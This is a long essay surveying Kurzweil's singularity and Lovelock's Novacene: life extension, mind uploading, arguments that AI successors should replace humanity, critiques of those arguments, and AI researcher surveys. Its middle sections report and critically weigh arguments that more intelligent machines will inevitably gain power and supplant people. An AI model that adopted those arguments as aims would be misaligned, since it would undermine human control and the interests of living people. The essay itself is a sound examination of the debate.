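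Kurzweil told Jefferson Public Radio (2025) that he doesn't "guarantee immortality," because people would still die of accidents and some diseases. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) quotes his claim that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. A young American adult has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year. If that risk never rose, about 37% of people would survive another thousand years. But the risk doubles about every eight years from middle age on, and no treatment has been shown to stop this.

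Ageing research has had successes in animals. In 2025 a team at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported that two cancer drugs together lengthened the lives of mice by about 30%. Other researchers have used a few genes to return old cells to a more youthful state, and in January 2026 American regulators cleared the first human trial of this method, for diseases of the optic nerve. A treatment that rejuvenates part of an eye would be a great advance, but the heart, blood vessels and brain would still age as before. No one is confirmed to have lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

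According to MIT SHASS, Kurzweil expects simulated "digital trials" to replace medical trials in people, which would remove the main delay. Simulating what a drug does over 40 years would still need evidence from people who have taken it for a long time, or an early measurement that reliably predicts the long-term result. Researchers have candidates for such measurements, including chemical marks on DNA, but have not yet shown that lowering them makes people live longer.

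### Copying a brain

Mind uploading means running a working copy of a particular brain on a computer. This requires at least a map of the brain's neurons and their connections (a connectome), a model of how each neuron behaves, and a computer large enough to run the simulation.

Brain mapping has advanced quickly. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Another group used the diagram to build a simple simulation and predict which neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar. Most of the predictions they tested in live flies were right. So a wiring diagram alone can explain some behaviour, even though the much smaller worm diagram from 1986 explained less than people hoped.

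A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The most detailed map of human brain tissue, also from 2024, covers one cubic millimetre and takes up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so mapping it at the same resolution would take about 1.7 million petabytes. The method also destroys the tissue, because researchers cut it into thousands of slices. The images do not directly show how strong each connection between neurons is or how hormones and other chemicals change it, both of which may help make one person's memories differ from another's.

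Computing is probably the easiest of the three problems. Scanning could improve greatly with better microscopes and AI that traces the neurons. But nobody knows how much detail a copy would need in order to remember a childhood, so there is no sound basis for predicting when uploading will be possible.

### Swapping the neurons one by one

Even a perfect copy might not be the same person. Philosophers have therefore taken particular interest in replacing the brain gradually, which resembles Kurzweil's merger. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a robot surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain layer by layer. In the paper that set out the argument for AI+ and AI++, Chalmers imagined tiny robots that each attach to a neuron, learn to imitate it and then take its place.

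Suppose the robots replace all 86 billion of a woman's neurons over ten years, or about 270 a second. She carries on with her usual life and notices nothing. At the end her brain is entirely artificial, and its state is data. A technician then copies the data into a second body, which wakes up with her memories and, like her, expects to go home to her husband.

Chalmers thinks she stays conscious throughout the swap. If her experience faded as her neurons were replaced, at some stage she would see a washed-out pink and sincerely insist that it was bright red. He finds it very hard to believe that she could be wrong about nearly everything she felt while her brain worked perfectly. Some people with brain damage do deny that they are blind, but their brains malfunction in ways that doctors can detect, and hers by assumption does not.

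John Searle thought the experience might still fade. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he imagined a patient who is horrified to find himself going blind during such a replacement, while he hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Searle held that brains cause consciousness through their particular biology, much as stomachs digest food, and that running the right program is not enough. Silicon might have the same power, but normal behaviour would not prove it. Chalmers can reply that the patient's horror is a new thought, and nothing in the brain has changed that could produce it. This reply seems strong against Searle's story, but weaker against the possibility that the patient's thoughts continue and his feelings don't.

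Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right continuity with a person's memories, intentions and character, and that identity matters much less. If a machine destroyed a traveller and built an exact replica on Mars, Parfit thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival. He considered whether the replica was "really" the traveller an empty question once all the facts were known.

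| | After the slow swap | The copy, while the first woman lives on | The copy, if the first woman is then destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Conscious, and probably still her | Conscious, but someone else | Conscious, but perhaps not her |
| Parfit | About as good as ordinary survival | Has most of what matters, although there are now two people | About as good as ordinary survival |
| Searle | Conscious only if the devices can do what neurons do | Not conscious if it is merely a running program | Probably the end of her |

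The copy is a problem for anyone who thinks that being a person is only a matter of having the right pattern. The two women cannot be one person, since one could be in London while the other is in Lima. Yet if she survives the slow swap, it is hard to say why a faster one would kill her. Chalmers himself notes that a swap could take ten years, a day or a millionth of a second, and that the fastest version looks just like destroying a brain and building a replica. He would still choose the gradual method for himself, which seems prudent, since he would survive it under more theories.

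Kurzweil told *The Guardian* in 2024 that his fallback was to be frozen if he died too soon, and that he also planned to create a "replicant" of himself. This avatar would draw on records of his life, like the one he made of his father. It would lack most of his memories, so even by Parfit's generous standard there is little reason to call it survival.

### A mind that is mostly machine

Kurzweil's robots would mainly add to the brain. He told WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain* that the non-biological part of human intelligence would come to predominate. If intelligence expanded a millionfold by 2045, as he predicts, the biological part would make up about a millionth of the total. Losing it would then seem trivial, unless only the biological part could feel anything.

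Kurzweil sees no sharp break in merging with machines, because people already think with the help of smartphones. According to Engadget, he calls the fact that phones are outside the body "an arbitrary distinction". Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019) makes a similar point about language and writing, which everyone has to learn and which made human life more artificial long ago. Miles reports that Kurzweil expects people who merge with machines to be funnier, sexier and better at expressing love.

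The location of the machinery does seem unimportant. A woman with an artificial hippocampus (the part of the brain that forms new memories) would still be human, just as she would be with an artificial hip. What the machinery does matters more. If a system proposes the ideas, judges them and picks one, its owner does little beyond feeling responsible for the choice, whereas someone who uses a notebook still decides what to write in it.

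Connecting brains to the cloud raises problems that an artificial hip does not. If a million people used the same artificial neocortex, most of each person's thinking would happen in a shared system, and they might become far more alike than people are now. The company that ran it could change its customers' opinions with a software update, or cut off most of their ability to think if they stopped paying. These problems are partly about ownership and law, so better nanobots alone would not solve them.

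Kurzweil's best reply is that people already change enormously without ceasing to be themselves. A forty-year-old may remember only a few scraps of being four, and has gained nearly all their abilities since. A mind could grow a great deal more in the same way. If the person's own character guides that growth, so that the machine part develops from what the person cares about, a mostly machine mind could still belong to a human future. If the cloud arrives complete, with its own habits and aims, the merger is closer to that of the mitochondrion with its host cell.

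Kurzweil sometimes describes a less comfortable future than merging with AI. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he calls 2045 the point "where we no longer have control of AI", but a person who had truly merged with AI would presumably have some control over it.

### The case for welcoming successors

Some writers think that people should be content to be replaced. Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" because they would inherit its culture and knowledge, but not its genes. In *Robot* (1999) he argued that people, like parents, should give these descendants every advantage and bow out when they could no longer contribute.

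Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, made a related case in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks succession is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation imposes a single view of how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
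4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

The successors Sutton describes may be AI or "augmented humans", so the kind of merger Kurzweil predicts would also count. Sutton regards the change as one of four great stages of the universe, after dust formed stars, stars made planets and planets gave rise to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. He says people can choose to see such minds as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

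The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), goes further and argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds with every trait that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
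3. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Human lives fall well short of the best possible, and the resources they use could support much better artificial lives.
5. So people should let their species die out and devote the resources to its successors.

He supports the third step by comparing it with a view most people accept, that it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Most of the people who suffered from the ruined climate would owe their existence to that choice, since a different policy would have led to different births. The choice must therefore be wrong because it brings about the worse of two futures, not because it makes particular people worse off than they would have been. If so, there is equal reason to bring about a better future.

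Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humanity could instead dwindle over the generations, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. If each generation were half the size of the one before, a population of 8.3 billion would disappear in about 33 generations, or a thousand years. Shiller leaves open whether this gradual decline is a duty or merely "the good and decent thing".

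Shiller also considers Kurzweil's alternative of improving people instead. He replies that evolution did not make human bodies easy to repair, so starting afresh will probably be easier, and that bodies need a great deal of food and land. He may be right that replacing people would be easier and use fewer resources, but he gives no weight to what existing people would gain from living on in improved form, which is the whole attraction of the merger.

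Lovelock cares less about happiness than about understanding. He thinks the cosmos came to know itself through humans, and that they will pass on that ability. "Do not be depressed by this. We have played our part," he writes in a passage quoted by Appleyard. He compares humans with the first photosynthesisers, which prepared the world for what came next. In the extract about the cyborgs, he says the end of biological life should make people "proud as well as sad".

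### Would the successors feel anything?

The appeal of these futures depends heavily on whether the machines are conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a society with great technical and economic achievements in which nobody is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. If the machines had no experience, Shiller's utopia would contain no well-being, and Moravec's descendants would have inherited a culture that nobody enjoyed. Lovelock could perhaps say that the universe still contained understanding, but his "shout of joy" at the growth of knowledge, quoted in the London Review of Books, suggests that he wanted someone to be glad of it.

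Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to think that people could never know whether they had created artificial minds, but he argues that this doubt does not affect the moral question, because a better science of consciousness might remove it. He also gives a short argument that artificial minds would be conscious. If artificial neurons can do what natural ones do, the right arrangement of them will act as people do, and there would then be considerable pressure to think that it feels as people do. Searle would reject that last step. The argument also applies best to a close imitation of a brain, which today's language models are not.

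The doubt is at least a strong reason to wait. Suppose the artificial utopia would last a million years, and that a thousand years of research would settle whether its inhabitants were conscious. Waiting would lose 0.1% of that time. If people went ahead at once with even a 1% chance that the inhabitants were not conscious, the expected loss would be ten times as large, and no humans would remain to correct the mistake.

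### Who agreed to it?

Shiller and Sutton both say that the change should be voluntary, but it is difficult to see how a species could go extinct voluntarily. Suppose 99% of people chose to have no children and the other 1%, or 83 million people, had three per couple. Each generation of the minority would be 50% larger than the last, and the population would return to 8.3 billion within about 350 years. Replacement by consent therefore requires everyone to agree for centuries. Otherwise, someone must apply pressure, for example by taking away the land and energy that the remaining people need. Shiller would allow a small number of humans to live on for the sake of diversity, but this does not help those who want larger communities.

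According to the Earthbound Report, Lovelock's 2014 book describes a plan for a few million survivors to live in air-conditioned cities until electronic life could take over, but Lovelock doesn't say what would happen to everyone else.

Defenders of succession can answer that no generation consents to the next one. Sutton points out that children grow up with values that seem strange to their grandparents, and few people think the grandparents should have a veto. But parents usually choose to have their children and have years to influence them, whereas a handful of companies would be building successors for everyone. Patel, using the comparison to children that Sutton favours, argues that good parents don't plan their children's careers but do try to bring them up to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach.

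Living people may also have to give up more than Shiller assumes. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what people do would lose its point if they knew humanity would soon die out. A cancer researcher, for instance, works mainly for patients not yet born. Artificial successors might give physicists a reason to continue, but would give the cancer researcher less of one. If many people felt this way, the sacrifice would no longer be small, and Shiller's principle would not apply.

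Shiller suspects that such attachment to humanity is a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. Bernard Williams rejected that comparison in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who concluded that the universe would be better without humans. He thought that a person who tried to judge their plan impartially would have misunderstood the situation, and could reasonably be asked whose side they were on. This kind of loyalty explains how someone could wish artificial minds well and still decline to make way for them, but it does not excuse cruelty to other beings, human or artificial.

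### Inevitable, natural and good

Lovelock presents machines succeeding humans as the next stage of evolution. The London Review of Books objects that this makes events seem inevitable and "leaves no room for justice", because nobody has to answer for what nature does. Natural selection also produced malaria and the worms that blind people, and doctors are right to fight both. Lovelock's example of photosynthesisers is troubling too, since the oxygen they released was poisonous to much of the life around them.

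A natural process can also be good, but that needs a separate argument. Lovelock's argument is that cyborgs would understand the cosmos better than people do. But he also expects natural selection to govern them. If it does, the cyborgs that spread fastest might be those that put no effort into cosmology, and his reason for welcoming them would no longer hold.

Sutton is more careful. He says that succession could turn out well or badly, and that he is only trying to be realistic about what is coming. Patel accepts the four steps and replies that this is why the details matter. He points out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that future humans could be Nazis, so neither change nor kinship is enough to make an outcome welcome. Sutton answers that most people have never had much influence over the world, that its present state is "pretty bad",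 and that insisting on a particular future is somewhat aggressive. This is a weak reason to accept one irreversible change that would determine the next thousand years, though it is a fair warning against trying to plan them.

The steps are also less certain than Sutton and Patel suppose. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* objects that Sutton confuses intelligence with life. Bacteria pursue their own goals without being intelligent, and an intelligent machine might pursue only the goals people give it. Such a machine could be far cleverer than its owners and never take power from them, although nobody knows how to guarantee this.

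Countries can also agree to control a dangerous technology without a world government. Lovelock's detector revealed chlorofluorocarbons in the air, and other scientists worked out that they damage the ozone layer. In 1987, governments that agreed on little else signed the Montreal Protocol to limit these chemicals. Every country eventually joined, and production nearly stopped. AI would be much harder to control because it is more profitable and far more useful to armies. But the treaty is a reason to doubt that disagreement about how to run the world makes succession inevitable.

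## How reviewers and scholars have judged the two ideas

Most reviewers enjoyed *Novacene* more than they believed it. In *Nature*, Tim Radford found Lovelock persuasive as a writer but left open whether his predictions would come true. Steven Poole of the *Guardian* welcomed Lovelock's "infectious, almost absurdist optimism" as a relief from gloomier books about the environment. Powell, who interviewed Lovelock that year, thought he might be "the happiest pessimist" he had ever spoken to. *The Economist* called the book "mind-stretching stuff", but mostly described Lovelock and his ideas without assessing either. In the *Daily Telegraph*, Roger Lewis was less charmed by its "rambling optimism" and gave the book two stars out of five.

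The warmest review came from Lovelock's friend Gribbin, who in *When Computers Rule the World* judged *Novacene* as important as anything Lovelock had written. Gribbin disclosed the friendship and said he would have ignored the book if it had been the ramblings of a great mind in decline, so by his own account he would not have published a bad review.

In the environmental magazine Resurgence, the journalist Russell Warfield called the book "unapologetically loopy". He found its pages on an Earth as hot as Venus among the most frightening he had ever read, but took some comfort in the thought that humans are one link in a chain of life and not its end point.

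### Where the reviewers' doubts lay

Reviewers who checked particular claims tended to be harsher. Meehan Crist, reviewing *Novacene* for the London Review of Books, thought it lively and "a bit nuts". She complained that it has no citations, which matters more when an author gets facts wrong. Lovelock had earlier repeated a false story that a ban on the insecticide DDT caused a huge rise in malaria deaths. In *Novacene* he says Moore's law has been proved right, although the growth it describes was already slowing. Crist also noted that he never considers whether people might cut their emissions in time. In her most generous reading, Lovelock was a very old man who was sure humanity was doomed, but who refused nihilism and wanted humanity's existence to have meant something.

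Poole accepted that such machines might come but still saw reasonable cause for alarm about how they would behave. *Consequences of the Novacene*, a review from Bio Based Press, raised the same concern. The reviewer was happy for computers to outdo doctors and Go champions, but not for weapons to develop their own intelligence, and wrote that such machines might look kindly on people, "or they might not." Lovelock also condemned autonomous weapons, but he did not explain why the peace he expected would extend to machines built to kill.

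Lovelock's attack on language also got a mixed reception. He thought that speech had confined humans to step-by-step reasoning, and that cyborgs would be more intuitive because they would think without it. The Economist considered this his most impassioned argument, and Poole called the case against logic "ropey". The theologian Marius Dorobantu (2021), in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, thought Lovelock had it backwards, since machines had always been better at explicit reasoning than at intuition. Both predictions now look doubtful. Today's leading AI systems learned mainly from human language, which Lovelock expected AI to do without. They are also good at recognising patterns that nobody has spelled out, which looks more like intuition than Dorobantu expected.

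Scientists who valued Gaia did not necessarily accept Lovelock's predictions about cyborgs. Grinspoon told Powell that he doubted the predictions about AI, but he also called Gaia "quite key" to understanding life in the universe. The physicist Paul Davies found Gaia useful for stressing how biological and geological cycles are linked. Lovelock's reputation rests on having been right about something that biologists had ridiculed, but Gaia's partial success is little reason to trust his predictions about AI, which he had never worked on.

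Krzanowski recommended Lovelock's book for its stimulating ideas, but found the idea of benevolent cyborgs "too farfetched and nebulous to argue about in any systematic way". He preferred the judgement of an AI researcher, Michael Wooldridge, who did not foresee machines with general intelligence. That preference was sensible in 2021, although Wooldridge was writing before ChatGPT and was not responding to Lovelock.

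### Who has taken up the word

"Novacene" joins a Latin word for "new" to a Greek one, so it means roughly "new new". Höller takes the repetition to be deliberate. Scholars have used the word occasionally since 2019, mostly in the humanities and usually to make a point of their own:

- In philosophy, *We are nature* starts from Lovelock's remark that the Anthropocene is "an expression of nature" and not a crime against it. It compares Gaia with the God of the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who held that God and nature are the same thing.
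- In the study of Gaia as an idea, Gaian Systems' *Lynn Margulis, Autopoietic Gaia, and the Novacene* presents the book as a break with Margulis. Her Gaia was autopoietic, meaning that it continually produces itself, and Lovelock's new version ends up without its living parts.
- In art criticism, Höller treats the book as a summary of what "digital ecology" could mean. He is more sympathetic than most, and thinks that machines with an interest in a habitable planet might offer the only ecological rescue available.
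- In research on life in the universe, *Gaia as Solaris* (2022) cites the book in passing. It discusses whether a biosphere could come under a single controlling intelligence and notes that Lovelock seems to be thinking along similar lines.

Earth scientists have shown little interest in the thesis. *The new Geological Age that never was* (2026) comes closest to engaging with it. It calls the emergence of AI an "undeniable new landslide event" for the Earth and uses Lovelock's name for it, but treats the Novacene as a further set of problems within an accelerating Anthropocene. It also attributes to Lovelock a moderate optimism that depends on suitable regulation, a much milder position than that of his book, in which people no longer make the rules.

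AI researchers seem to have ignored the Novacene almost completely, and the recent work on self-improving AI builds instead on Good, Chalmers and economists' models of growth. This is unsurprising, because Lovelock offers no equation or measurement they could test. Most of his distinctive claims are about the planet, so Earth scientists would have to judge them.

### The epoch that geologists turned down

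The Novacene is supposed to follow the Anthropocene, which geologists have declined to recognise. In February 2024 the responsible subcommission of the International Union of Geological Sciences voted 12 to 4 against adding the Anthropocene to the geological time scale, according to APuZ's *Anthropozän* (2025). The union confirmed the vote in March. The current epoch is officially still the Holocene, which began about 11,700 years ago.

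The proposal the geologists voted on would have started the Anthropocene in 1952, when fallout from hydrogen bombs left plutonium in the mud of a Canadian lake. Lovelock's version starts 240 years earlier, with Newcomen's engine. Opponents of the proposal argued that people had been changing the planet for thousands of years, and that a span shorter than one lifetime was too brief for an epoch.

Many of these geologists preferred to call the Anthropocene an event, a view that the Breakthrough Institute's *Moving On from the Anthropocene* takes up. An epoch needs a boundary that geologists can find at the same date all over the world, whereas an event can begin at different times in different places and still be as drastic as any epoch. The Great Oxidation, when photosynthesising microbes filled the air with oxygen, was one such event. Lovelock compares the coming of the cyborgs to the work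 of those microbes, so calling the Anthropocene an event would fit his account quite well.

Such a committee would be less likely to approve the Novacene than the Anthropocene. Geologists define epochs by layers that already exist, and a future age has none. Lovelock also defines the Novacene by which beings are the most intelligent, and that would leave no trace in rock unless the machines changed the planet's chemistry. If the Novacene lasted only a century, as he once guessed, it would also be far too short to count as an epoch. These objections don't make it less likely that machines will surpass people. The subcommission expected "Anthropocene" to remain an invaluable term for human influence on the Earth, and "Novacene" could also survive as an informal term.

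### Kurzweil in 2005 and twenty years later

*The Singularity Is Near* also entertained many readers it did not convince. In the *New York Times*, Janet Maslin found it startling in its scope and bravado but thought much of it unrealistic. Davies, the physicist who later defended Gaia, reviewed it for *Nature* as great fun that readers should take with "a huge dose of salt". Bill Gates, in a line for the cover, called Kurzweil the best predictor of AI he knew. The libertarian law professor Glenn Reynolds wrote favorably about the singularity in a chapter of his 2006 book *An Army of Davids*, which celebrates technology for giving power to individuals.

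Experts on the mind were scathing. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, called Kurzweil's work "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas", in a passage that Dorobantu quotes. He compared it to good food blended with dog excrement, because a reader could no longer separate the good ideas from the bad. In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker said there was not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity, and that people had once pictured domed cities and commuting by jetpack just as vividly.

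By the time *The Singularity Is Nearer* came out in June 2024, chatbots had made Kurzweil's predictions seem more credible. *Wired* ran an interview that month under a headline that began "If Ray Kurzweil Is Right (Again)". In 2023 Hofstadter had said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, because he had thought machines that rivalled people were probably centuries away. Hinton had told the *New York Times* that he used to think they were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. These reversals are significant because both men knew the subject well and had nothing to gain by admitting a mistake. But they changed their minds about machine intelligence, and that doesn't support Kurzweil's predictions about nanobots or escaping ageing. His work still mixes good ideas with bad ones, though more of it has turned out to be good than Hofstadter thought.

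In 2005 reviewers mostly asked whether the machines would come, but by 2024 a few very rich companies were trying to build them, so critics also asked who would own them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named Kurzweil among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. In 2025 the science journalist Adam Becker attacked the same outlook in *More Everything Forever*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "Silicon Valley's crusade to control the fate of humanity". Becker doubts the forecasts for much the same reasons as Modis and Allen, but he objects at least as strongly to the values behind them. In his view, those values reduce every problem to one of technology, promise endless growth to people who profit from it, and offer an escape from death.

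### The singularity as a religion

In 1998, the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod had a character call the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison into a theory in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in the work of Moravec and Kurzweil. In both, people feel trapped in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and hope to enter it in purified bodies. Kurzweil sees biology as the flaw and expects a new world that runs on computers, where people have bodies that do not age.

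Dorobantu extends the comparison to Lovelock, arguing that both men cast humanity as a midwife to the intelligence that will fill the universe. This presupposes that the universe has a purpose, which science cannot show. He also questions the point of such a purpose, asking what matter would do next if all of it became intelligent. He finds an answer in Christianity, where the universe has value as a place where people can meet God, and humans are already "in a way enough".

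Dorobantu also sees a moral danger here. If spreading intelligence were the highest good, people might come to value a human life only for what it contributed, and to treat anyone who refused enhancement as a wrongdoer. He grants that neither Kurzweil nor Lovelock intends this. He is defending a rival account of human destiny, but readers can accept his objection to a cosmic purpose without sharing his faith.

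Kurzweil says he reached his conclusions by studying trends, not through faith. He has sometimes weakened that case, as when he answered "Not yet" after being asked in the documentary *Transcendent Man* whether God exists.

A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* traces the idea of a perfected intelligence back to Christian thinking about the end of the world, but accepts that a real intelligence explosion would be cause for concern. The way to test such a prediction is to examine the evidence for it, whatever inspired it.

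Researchers can test one implication of the religious reading, that forecasters who choose dates out of hope will tend to expect salvation just before their own deaths. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no such pattern. Kurzweil, who would be 97 in 2045, seems to fit it. Wishful thinking may explain his date for the end of ageing, but it doesn't explain AI forecasts in general.

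Lovelock also depends more on the cosmic story than Kurzweil does. Kurzweil could drop his claims about the destiny of the universe and keep both his dates. Without the cosmic story, Lovelock could keep his prediction but would lose most of his reason for welcoming it, because he is consoled for the end of humanity by the belief that the cosmos will go on becoming conscious.

### An ideology that suits the industry

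Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more political criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, which also aimed to breed or engineer better humans. They argue that the movements gave the founders and funders of the leading AI companies the goal of building AGI, and that the promise of utopia makes present harms, such as badly paid data work and biased systems, seem acceptable.

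An article on the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech page is similarly critical of optimists and "doomers", who think that superintelligence may destroy humanity. According to the article, both groups believe in the same "quasi-magical entity" and disagree only about whether it will be friendly or hostile.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing transhumanism, replied that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about almost everything and leaves out socialists and feminists who held similar hopes. The disagreements are real. Some of the best-known rationalists want governments to stop AGI research altogether, which goes against the interests of the industry selling it. The history is also weaker evidence than Gebru and Torres suggest, because statistics has roots in eugenics too, and people rightly continue to use it.

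Their strongest argument, which doesn't depend on the history, is that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a defined use, and such a system has none. That would be a good reason for caution even if every AI founder had pure motives. Self-interest is also a reason to check a forecast more carefully. Kurzweil has worked for Google since 2012, but he first published his date for human-level AI 13 years before he joined.

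This reading doesn't fit Lovelock well, since he worked alone in the English countryside and had no AI company to promote. But Crist's complaint that his fatalism leaves no room for justice is also political.

### A serious idea with an embarrassing tone

Chalmers thought academics had neglected an important argument. In his 2010 paper he said that the singularity had been discussed mainly on internet forums and in popular books, and suggested that its speculative flavour had put scholars off. The history gives him some support, since few colleagues took up Good's 1965 paper even though Good was an eminent statistician. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, took Kurzweil seriously and was alarmed enough to publish "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in 2000. Dorobantu calls its appearance a "moment of chilling public realization", and thinks such an article would hardly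 make headlines today.

Philosophers now take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously enough to argue with it. In 2024, Thorstad rejected it premise by premise in an academic journal, which is the kind of scrutiny Chalmers had asked for.

Critics laughed at Kurzweil's plan to live for centuries and recreate his father. He had very little evidence for those claims, and a more sober tone would not have made them better supported. But the critics were wrong to dismiss his predictions about machine intelligence on the same grounds. Some of his admirers now make the opposite mistake by treating the progress of chatbots as a reason to trust him on ageing.

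## What AI experts and the public expect

AI researchers now expect human-level AI much sooner than they did ten years ago, though most expect it later than Kurzweil does. The public is more worried than the researchers, and many people don't want anyone to build machines more intelligent than humans. It is hard to tell how firmly anyone holds these views, because a small change in a question can shift the answers by decades.

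### When researchers expect human-level AI

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, which in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the latest results, which were collected in December 2024 but did not appear until September 2026.

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which will exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". As Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, it counts as soon as someone could build such machines, whether or not anyone uses them. A smaller group of researchers instead said when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts reach a 50% chance in these years:

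| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2024 dates come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

The two columns contradict each other. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In 2024 it was 56 years later. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and could not explain it, but they suggest possible causes. Researchers who got the occupations question had to think first about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them more cautious. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about when employers would actually replace their staff.

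Forecasts also depend on whether researchers are asked for a year or a probability. In 2023 half of them gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of the machines existing, and the other half gave the chance of such machines within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point fell in roughly 2040 (17 years ahead) for the first group and roughly 2057 (34 years ahead) for the second. AI Impacts gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must also choose a curve to fit to each person's answers and a way to combine the curves. The date of 2042 is therefore less precise than it looks.

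The change between surveys is more informative, because the wording stayed almost the same. Between October 2023 and December 2024, the estimated time until even odds fell from 24 years to 18, although little more than a year had passed. That drop is no reason to expect the date to keep moving, because a researcher who expects to give an earlier date next year already has reason to give it now. The answers also predate the progress of 2025 and 2026.

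Only 10% of the people invited in 2024 replied, and those who find the future of AI exciting or alarming may have been more likely to reply. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that in the previous round, authors with more than 1,000 citations were about 30% less likely to take part than the average author. But those who did were about as likely as other respondents to give at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, so their lower participation probably did not distort that result much.

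### Whether they expect an intelligence explosion

Some of the researchers instead rated how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion, in the loose sense, was to be broadly correct. The argument says that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in less than five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 answers.

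| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

About half of the researchers gave the argument at least roughly even odds of being right. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* puts the share at 54% that year. But in both 2016 and 2023, only 29% thought the argument was likely to be right, and nearly half thought it unlikely. The 2023 figures are based on about 300 answers, so differences of a few points mean little.

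Researchers' views on the chance of an intelligence explosion barely changed in those seven years, while their predicted date for machines that can do every task moved 14 years earlier. They apparently came to think that human-level AI was closer without becoming more confident that an explosion would follow it.

Another group in 2023 gave a median chance of 20% that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 80% within thirty years. A third group gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of that point, and 60% within thirty. So the typical researcher thought that superintelligence would probably come within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence, but probably not within two.

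Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. This split doesn't show which group is right, because company researchers see unpublished work but their careers, and often their savings, depend on it.

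The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) also surveyed the field for a report it published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents who held this view could still expect AGI to arrive soon by another method.

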